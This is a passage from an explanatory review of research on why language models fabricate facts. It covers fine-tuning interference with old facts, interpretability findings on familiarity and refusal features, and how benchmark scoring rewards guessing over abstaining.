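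Now the model trains on the new fact that Bergadena is in Greece. With the usual training penalty, a small step raises the score of Greece in proportion to $1 - p_{\text{Greece}}$, and lowers the score of every other country in proportion to its current probability. In the grid, a step of size $\eta$ adds

$$\Delta W = \eta \, (u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar{u}) \, k_{\text{Bergadena}}^\top$$

where $\bar{u}$ is the average of all the country vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them for Bergadena. The grid is shared, so the step also changes the scores for Milan:

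$$\text{change in } s_y(\text{Milan}) = \eta \, \langle u_y, u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar{u} \rangle \times \langle k_{\text{Bergadena}}, k_{\text{Milan}} \rangle$$

The first factor depends only on the countries, and the second is the overlap between the two places.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that Italy scores 3.0 for Milan and Greece scores 1.0, so Italy leads by 2.0. For Bergadena, the model currently gives Greece a probability of 0.1 and Italy 0.3, because the name sounds Italian. Let $\eta$ be 1, let the overlap between the places be 0.7, and suppose that the vectors of different countries don't overlap at all. Then for Milan:

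1. The score of Greece rises by (1 − 0.1) × 0.7 = 0.63.
2. The score of Italy falls by 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.
3. Italy's lead shrinks by 0.84, from 2.0 to 1.16.

The model still places Milan in Italy, but three new facts like this one would be enough to make it answer Greece. If the overlap were only 0.05, as it might be for an identifier, each fact would reduce Italy's lead by 0.06, and the change would take 34 facts.

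In reality the country vectors overlap slightly, so each new fact also nudges the scores of countries it has nothing to do with, some up and some down. With vectors of $d$ dimensions, these chance overlaps have a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$. Random nudges partly cancel out, so their squares add up instead of their sizes, and the total disturbance to Milan's scores is typically around

$$\eta \sqrt{S/d}, \qquad \text{where } S = \text{number of new facts} \times \text{average squared overlap with Milan}$$

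The probability of losing the fact depends on how Italy's original lead, $m$, compares with this disturbance:

$$P(\text{Milan is forgotten}) \approx g\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}\right)$$

where $g$ is a function that falls as the ratio rises. So a fact is more at risk if there are more new facts, if they overlap with it more, or if the model was less sure of it to begin with. The last prediction holds up well. Facts that the model had known with only some prompts fell from about 64% to 43%, a bigger loss than for the highly known ones.

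However, the equation doesn't easily explain the result for the million identifiers. Kaplan and colleagues argue that $S$ stays small for them because they overlap so little with real places, but the measured similarity was 0.45, which isn't small. Ten thousand name-like places with an overlap of 0.71 give a $\sqrt{S}$ of about 71, while a million identifiers with an overlap of 0.45 give 450. The identifiers should therefore have done far more damage, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names. The equation can fit these results only if the overlap that matters is below about 0.07 for identifiers. That is possible, since much of the measured similarity may be common to all the model's inputs and have no influence on which country it chooses. Without that correction, the equation predicts the right order of damage when the number of facts is the same, but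 not when both the number of facts and the overlap vary.

The derivation also assumes that the keys stay fixed during fine-tuning, but they moved. At a middle layer, the vectors for known places shifted by a cosine distance of about 0.05 early in training in every condition. The shift later rose to 0.11 when the invented places had name-like labels, but stayed near 0.05 when they had identifiers. The vectors for known and invented places also moved apart on average, so the model was not simply merging Milan with Bergadena.

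The example suggests that wrong answers should come from the new facts, as "Greece" does. Kaplan and colleagues report how many known facts the model lost, but not which wrong countries it gave. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) offer more direct evidence in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They trained models on 1,320 unusual texts, one at a time, and found that the key word of a new text then became more likely in unrelated contexts, an effect they call priming. Priming was stronger when the word had been less probable before training, and this held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. This fits the equation loosely, because a less probable answer needs a larger change to the weights. But a theory based on similar names doesn't explain why the priming occurred in unrelated contexts.

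### Learning new facts without losing old ones

If interference causes the loss, it should be possible to prevent the loss while still teaching the model new facts. Kaplan and colleagues did this with self-distillation. They first trained the model for one pass on known facts to teach it the question format, then saved a copy. As the model learned the new facts, they penalized it whenever its next-token probabilities moved away from the copy's.

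Self-distillation reduced the drop in accuracy on known facts from about 15 points with ordinary fine-tuning to about 2, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. Four methods that restrict how far the weights can move were much less effective. The best of them ended with 83.4% accuracy on the known facts, compared with 90.8% for self-distillation and 78.0% for ordinary fine-tuning.

Self-distillation is a useful remedy, but its success isn't strong evidence about the cause. It holds the model's outputs in place, so it should reduce the damage whether that comes from interference or from a habit of guessing. A more informative variant of the experiment restricted the penalty to the copy's 76 most probable tokens, which worked about as well as using the whole vocabulary. Restricting it to 76 random tokens didn't help, so it is the balance between the right answer and its plausible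 rivals that needs protecting.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested self-distillation on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses in which facts appear only incidentally. Accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7 points with self-distillation. The test had only 229 questions, and ordinary fine-tuning left accuracy just 2.6 points below where the model started. The problem may therefore be milder in ordinary use than in experiments where half the training data is new.

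### Similar wording matters more than similar meaning

"Bergadena" looks like a real city's name but has no meaning beyond what its pieces suggest. Its overlap with Bergamo could be due to spelling, but the model does treat such strings as city-like. A simple classifier trained on the model's vectors gave them an average probability of 71% of being a city, against 29% for identifiers.

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) separated wording from meaning in the questions but not in the names. They invented 3,000 people, such as Darreus Hsiao, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the facts for 2,000 of these people through further pretraining and left the other 1,000 unknown. Half of the known people were held out for the tests.

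The researchers then trained the model on a reasoning task about unknown people, such as naming the field that a person's subject belongs to. They tested it on variants of the task about known people and compared the results with those of a model trained only on known people.

| Test task compared with the trained task | Shared tokens | Drop in performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical | 100% | 25.6% |
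| Similar wording, same meaning | 97% | 18.8% |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 89% | 16.6% |
| Different wording, same meaning | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different wording, different meaning | 52% | 5.9% |

Changing the wording removed most of the damage, but changing only the meaning made little difference. This is hard to explain with schemas, because a schema concerns what things are and how they are related, so it should apply regardless of how a question is worded.

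Another experiment by Dang and colleagues gives new support to the habit explanation. They replaced some of the training questions about one attribute, such as a person's university, with questions about unknown people. When they kept the remaining questions about that attribute, accuracy fell slowly at first. When they removed them, so that every training question about universities was about an unknown person, accuracy fell sharply even with few such questions. If simple interference were the cause, the drop would depend mainly on the number of new facts. But if no training question about universities can be answered from memory, using the name to look up a university doesn't help the model answer, and it may stop doing so.

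Attention is the weight a model gives to each earlier token. After training on unknown people, the model gave less attention to the person's name when answering. Its answer then depends more on the rest of the question, which is the same for everyone, so we expect it to drift towards typical answers to that question.

However, changes in attention can't be the whole cause. When the researchers penalized changes in the attention layers' output, the model made far fewer errors, both about the same attribute and on real-world questions. But on the real-world questions, attention to the key name fell further while accuracy improved.

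Both mechanisms may be at work. Gekhman and colleagues found that training on unknown facts also lowered accuracy on seven kinds of question absent from the training set, though with a slope of only −3.0, compared with −8.3 for the kinds in it. They took this as evidence that the model had learned to produce answers without basing them on its knowledge. Interference between similar names can't easily explain why learning where a town is would affect answers about who founded a company. It could explain why accuracy fell more on the kinds of question in the training set.

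### Are the old facts gone?

The associative memory keeps its entry for Milan and Italy when it learns about Bergadena, but other entries outweigh that one. If real models work like this, the lost facts should still be in the weights, and the errors would be failures to recall them.

Dang and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this. They first trained a model only on unknown people, then finished with a short run on known people, which made up 20% of the training data. Accuracy on the test questions came close to that of a model trained only on known people. The final run included none of the people in the test, so the model must already have stored the answers. Mixing the same examples into the rest of the training at random helped less.

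These runs made three passes over the training data by default, probably too few for the model to learn most of the new facts. Recovery might be harder after the longer training that Gekhman et al. and Kaplan et al. used.

Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, tried to recover lost facts by steering. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on seven mixtures, ranging from no unknown facts to only unknown facts. Again, the models made more errors when trained on more unknown facts. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break the models' internal vectors into thousands of features, and picked out those that grew or shrank steadily with the share of unknown facts. They then strengthened or weakened one feature at a time in the models trained only on unknown facts.

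| Model | Trained on unknown facts | After steering the best feature | Trained on known facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 15.7% | 21.9% | 31.9% |

Changing a single feature closed between a fifth and two fifths of the gap in accuracy. For the best features, 72% to 87% of the recovered answers were ones the model trained on known facts also got right. Changing a feature adds no facts, so these results suggest that fine-tuning had disrupted access to knowledge the model still had.

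Some of the gain could come from better guessing. Many of the recovered answers were countries, and two of Llama's best features respond to places. A feature that steers the model towards likely countries would produce some right answers by luck, often the easy ones that the comparison model also got right. Dimakopoulos and colleagues note that the best settings pushed the features well past their normal levels, so steering did not simply reverse what fine-tuning had done.

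The labels "known" and "unknown" are not entirely stable either. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models on maybe-known facts only and then retested all the facts. Of the facts first labelled unknown, 3.4% had become answerable for Qwen2-7B and 8.3% for LLaMA3-8B, though the training set didn't contain them. In Qwen2-7B, 9.3% of the highly known facts dropped to weakly known or unknown. Part of this is chance, since the labels change somewhat even if one tests the same model twice. Still, a model can apparently lose some facts without training on any unknown ones. Kaplan and colleagues also found that training only on highly known facts reduced accuracy on weakly known facts from about 15% to about 5%, lower than when the training also included unknown facts.

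### Models trained on science

Developers fine-tune models on scientific papers to teach them new facts, which should put these models at risk of fabricating more. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) compared seven such models with the general models they were built on. Each model wrote a paragraph on each of 2,500 scientific concepts and then gave references for it.

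After scientific training, the share of claims supported by a survey paper on the topic fell in five of the seven pairs and was almost unchanged in the other two. The share of references that were real fell in all seven. Overall, the science models used slightly more assertive language while assigning lower probabilities to their own words, although the three larger ones assigned higher probabilities than the models they came from.

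The results are consistent with the laboratory experiments but can't confirm them. The models differed in training methods, data and subject matter, and nobody checked which facts were new to them. Abu Ahmad and colleagues list several other possible causes, including errors in the training papers. The automatic check of claims against survey papers also agreed with human judges barely more often than chance.

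### Interference without a schema

The knowledge-gap explanation fits these errors poorly. The model could answer the test questions before fine-tuning, and at least some of that knowledge seems to survive. The model did lack knowledge of some facts in the training examples, and training on those facts damaged its answers about other things.

The errors also don't require a schema. In the associative memory, Bergadena affects Milan only because their vectors are similar, and the memory contains no general knowledge about cities. In this respect, the interference resembles knowledge overshadowing.

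It is less certain whether the result extends to other kinds of facts and to larger models. Kaplan and colleagues ran the experiments with invented places on a model with 1.5 billion weights, and tested only the relation between a place and its country. They used a single relation so that only the names would vary, but the result might differ for names of people or films. They reproduced the basic finding in models with 7 to 8 billion weights, but did not repeat the overlap experiments in those models. The leading models are probably far larger.

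A schema could also be involved, because a place's name is a clue to its location. A model that has never stored the location of a small Italian town may still get it right because the name sounds Italian, and if it does so with every prompt, the fact counts as highly known. Kaplan and colleagues gave their invented names random countries, so Bergadena was as likely to be in Greece or Peru as in Italy. Training on a million such facts teaches the model that the sound of a name doesn't indicate the country. Random identifiers don't teach it this, and half-garbled names teach it only a little. Some of the 39 points could therefore come from the model unlearning a useful schema instead of losing individual facts.

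An experimenter could test this by giving the invented places countries that suit their names. If Bergadena is assigned to Italy and the loss on known places disappears, interference could still explain the original loss, because it would now push Milan towards the right answer too. The informative cases are known places with misleading names, such as a town in Peru with an Italian-sounding name. If interference is the cause, the model will start to put that town in Italy, even if it previously gave the right country. To find out whether random countries damage a schema, the experimenter would have to exclude every known place that another model could locate from its name alone, and measure how much of the loss remains.

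## What decides whether a model answers or says it does not know?

Missing knowledge and reconstruction both affect what answer a model has available, but neither leads to a fabrication unless the model asserts that answer. A model that never stored Freddie Frith's birthplace, and whose most likely guess is London, could still output "I don't know". Some researchers have looked inside models for what determines whether they answer or abstain, and found features that mark a name as familiar. Others blame the tests developers use to compare models, because most of them give no credit for abstaining.

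### A signal for familiar names

Sparse autoencoders, which Dimakopoulos and colleagues used to recover lost facts, express each of a model's internal vectors as a sum of a few directions, called features. Ideally each feature represents one recognisable concept, so researchers can see which concepts are active on a given word and strengthen or weaken them.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this tool on Google's Gemma 2, with questions about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Then they looked for features that were active on one group of names but not the other.

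Some features distinguished known names from unknown ones across all four kinds of name. One was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the altered names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The second was also more active on the titles of songs released after the model's training data ended.

To test whether these features affect the model's behavior, the researchers asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 model 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model declined to answer almost all of them, and it also declined a question about a famous basketball player. When they removed that feature's direction from the model's weights, it declined much less often. Strengthening the "known" feature had a smaller effect on average, but it could make the model fabricate. For example,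 the model normally declined to answer a question about an invented player called Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer when they strengthened the feature.

The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The changes were also large, about twice the length of the vectors they altered. Still, the researchers had found the features in the base model, which had not been trained to decline questions. So pretraining seems to produce a signal of familiarity, which fine-tuning then connects to declining.

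The signal doesn't distinguish missing knowledge from failed recall. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have stored facts about some "unknown" names but failed to recall them. The signal may also cause such failures. Some attention components carry facts from a name to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins, and they attend less to unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced their attention to known names too. A model that wrongly registers a name as unfamiliar might therefore lose access to facts it has stored, although the experiments didn't test this on naturally occurring errors.

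A model can also recognize a name but lack the particular fact requested. Ferrando and colleagues therefore searched separately for features that predict a wrong answer, using only questions the model had tried to answer. The best one, in an earlier small Gemma model, was stronger for a random wrong answer than for a random right one about 73% of the time (chance is 50%). In ordinary text, this feature responds, for example, to statements that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. So the model sometimes answers despite an internal sign that it lacks the answer.

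### Declining by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how such features influence one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built an easier-to-interpret substitute for parts of the model, used it to work out which features affect which, and tested the results by changing features in the original model.

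When researchers gave the model the fragment "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with pickleball. When they asked about Batkin's sport in the chat format, it apologised and said it could find no record of such a sports figure. The tracing suggests that the chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default. Unlike Batkin's name, a name like Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" ones. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named sports seemingly at random, including chess.

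This arrangement can fail when the model recognises a name but doesn't have the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, and when the researchers suppressed them enough, Claude declined to name a paper by Karpathy too.

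Association easily explains the content of the Karpathy error, since the paper is typical for somebody in that field. Nobody checked whether Claude had stored the titles of Karpathy's real papers, so it may or may not have known them. But the fabrication also required the familiar name, because without it Claude would probably have said it did not know.

Lindsey and colleagues say they have found only part of the mechanism. Their tracing method gives satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they had to change the features far beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects. Strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Michael Jordan, which went against their account.

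### A model that answers by default

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) tested this explanation on smaller open models and found that one works in the opposite way. Qwen3-1.7B answered 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after its training data ended.

| Kind of question | Right | Wrong | Declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
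| Well known | 89 | 54 | 0 |
| Obscure | 51 | 102 | 0 |
| After the training data ended | 95 | 246 | 147 |

The model answered every obscure question and got two thirds of them wrong. It declined only questions about recent events, nearly all of which mention a year. It therefore seems to decline because a question looks recent, not because it detects that it lacks the fact.

Kazei also searched a sparse autoencoder's 32,768 features for one that marks a coming fabrication. Declining to answer had a clear feature, but the features associated with wrong answers mostly reflected the topic or phrasing. This suggests that a fabrication in this model looks like an ordinary attempt to answer, but with the fact missing. The evidence is limited because the autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the model's vectors, so it could have missed a fabrication feature.

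Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Claude. Its overall accuracy was about the same as Qwen's, at 30% to 32%, but it declined 97.5% of the recent questions it failed to answer correctly, while Qwen declined 37% of those it failed. On a sample of PopQA, whose questions don't depend on recent events, Llama declined 62.9% and Qwen 1.7%. Kazei attributes the difference to training. Llama's developers identified questions that the model answered confidently but wrongly and trained it to decline them, much as Kang and colleagues did with unfamiliar questions. The published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such step. The models differ in other ways too, so a proper test would train the same base model with and without this step.

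Kazei's steering experiments show that the decision to decline can be superficial. Qwen's refusals nearly always begin "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei took 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly and, just before the first word of each new response, pushed the model's internal vector towards declining. With a strong enough push, 97% of the new responses opened like a refusal, but only 30% declined, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing Qwen to start with "As of my knowledge cutoff", without changing its vectors, worked about as well.

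A push in the opposite direction turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers and left 93% of correct answers correct. So Qwen could not have answered the questions it declined, which is unsurprising because they were about events after its training. The features that Ferrando and colleagues found act earlier, on the name itself, and may be closer to the mechanism that detects a gap in the model's knowledge.

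An automated check of the 400 least-verified questions flagged 22 as having wrong answers or false premises, and 107 of the "recent" facts predate the stated cutoff. Errors in the answer key can cause a right answer to be marked wrong, but they can't change whether a model refused, so the main contrast between the models should still hold.

### Familiarity in people and in models

Psychologists divide people's awareness of their own knowledge into monitoring, which is judging what they know, and control, which is acting on that judgement. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) take this distinction from Nelson and Narens and apply it to language models.

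Claude's error about Karpathy resembles the monitoring failure that, according to activation-monitoring theory, causes the DRM illusion. Claude recognised Karpathy's name and responded as if it knew one of his papers. In both cases, general familiarity replaced evidence about the particular question.

But in the DRM procedure the familiar item is the wrong answer itself, "sleep", whereas in Claude's case it was a name in the question, and Claude then guessed a plausible paper title. A closer human parallel would be somebody who recognises an actor's name, feels sure they can name one of the actor's films, and names one that starred someone else.

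People can also check where a memory came from, for example by recalling the words that were on the list. None of the experiments on models found a comparable check. The "known" features indicate that the model has some facts about a name, but not which facts or where it learned them. A person may find that nothing comes to mind, but a language model always has a next word available, even if that word is little better than a guess. It has to learn to produce "I don't know" like any other text.

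Models also differ in how much internal information they have for monitoring their own accuracy. Kazei tested how well a simple classifier could use a model's vectors, taken before it produced a word, to predict whether its answer would be right. On PopQA, the classifier for Llama 3.2 3B beat predictions based on the wording of the question by 24.9 percentage points. The advantage was only 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for a Qwen model more than twice that size. The Qwen models may therefore fail to abstain partly because they have little internal warning of their errors. Other models may have that warning but fail to use it when deciding whether to answer. Across 14 models, Şenol and colleagues found that those that abstained more often were not reliably better at matching their stated confidence to their accuracy, although 14 models are too few to rule out a connection.

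### Why a test can reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after fine-tuning because the usual tests reward it. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$$

and its expected score for abstaining is 0. Answering is therefore better whenever $p$ is above zero, however small it is. A model that guesses 1,000 birthdays it has never learned can expect 2 or 3 points and about 997 wrong answers. A model that abstains every time gets no points, and so ranks lower.

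Now suppose that a wrong answer costs $k$ points. The expected score for answering becomes

$$p - k(1-p)$$

which is above zero only if

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

A test designer who wants models to answer only when their confidence exceeds a threshold $t$ can set the penalty to $k = t/(1-t)$.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Expected score at 30% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
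| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

(Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but their own formula gives 3.)

In "Why Language Models Hallucinate", Kalai et al. examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its marking guide may still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains a fabrication. They doubt that more specialised hallucination tests would help much while the main benchmarks keep penalising abstention. They want the main benchmarks to state, in the instructions for each question, a confidence threshold for answering and the penalty for a wrong answer. The same model can then do best under every penalty by comparing its confidence with the stated threshold, whereas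 under a hidden threshold a bold model will do best with some penalties and a cautious one with others.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, and Kang and colleagues showed with reinforcement learning that scoring of this kind changes a model's behaviour when developers use it in training. It is less clear how much public benchmarks shape the training of commercial models, which Kalai and colleagues do not measure. The argument also covers only why guessing persists, not why it starts, since a base model guesses about facts missing from its training text without any benchmark to reward it.

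### The same ignorance, different answers

Recent models differ greatly in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on many topics. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and is the share of those on which the model guesses instead of abstaining. The rate doesn't show how confidently the model words its guesses.

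OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at its maximum effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The rate was 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model.

A model with a much lower rate than GPT-6.2 Astra's wouldn't necessarily know more, because the rate covers only questions that a model failed to answer correctly. Suppose that two models each answer 400 of 1,000 questions correctly, and that one has Astra's rate of 59% and the other a rate of 4%. The first gives 354 wrong answers and abstains on 246 questions, while the second abstains on 576 and gives only 24 wrong answers, almost fifteen times fewer. Even if the second model could answer only 100 of the questions correctly, it would give only 36 wrong answers. Astra's high rate doesn't reflect unusual ignorance, since only Claude Fable 5.2 answered a larger share of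 questions correctly on the same test.

Accuracy, too, depends on how readily a model guesses as well as on what it knows. Suppose both models have a 50% chance of being right on each of another 200 questions. If one answers them all and the other abstains, the first will get about 100 more right, although it has stored no more knowledge.

A newer model can guess much less often than its predecessor without knowing much more. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by only 4 points. The effect on the number of wrong answers depends on the starting accuracy. If that were 40%, a figure invented for illustration, wrong answers per 1,000 questions would fall from 552 to about 286. With the same gain in accuracy but no change in the hallucination rate, there would still be about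 515. Most of the improvement would therefore come from abstaining more.

Şenol and colleagues tried to compare models without the results depending on how much each model knows. Many of their 3,000 questions are about things a model can't have learned, such as invented people, events after its training or a value missing from a document in the prompt. The rest are about real but very obscure facts. The models' overall scores, which combine restraint with the accuracy of their stated confidence, ranged from 0.31 to 0.81 out of 1. Yet nearly all the models did almost perfectly when they only had to find information in a document. More knowledge can't help a model answer a question about an invented person, so most of the difference in scores probably reflects how developers trained the models to respond.

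The incentives may also be changing, because at least one prominent ranking rewards abstaining, as Kalai and colleagues had wanted. Artificial Analysis includes AA-Omniscience among the nine tests that make up its overall ranking of models (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026), and it attributes Gemini 4 Argon's gains in that ranking partly to fewer hallucinations (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). This doesn't show that Google trained the model with the ranking in mind.

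These rates cannot distinguish between the two explanations of fabrication. When a model abstains or guesses wrongly, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it and failed to recall it. Finding out which would require running a storage test like that of Calderon and colleagues on the questions each model missed.
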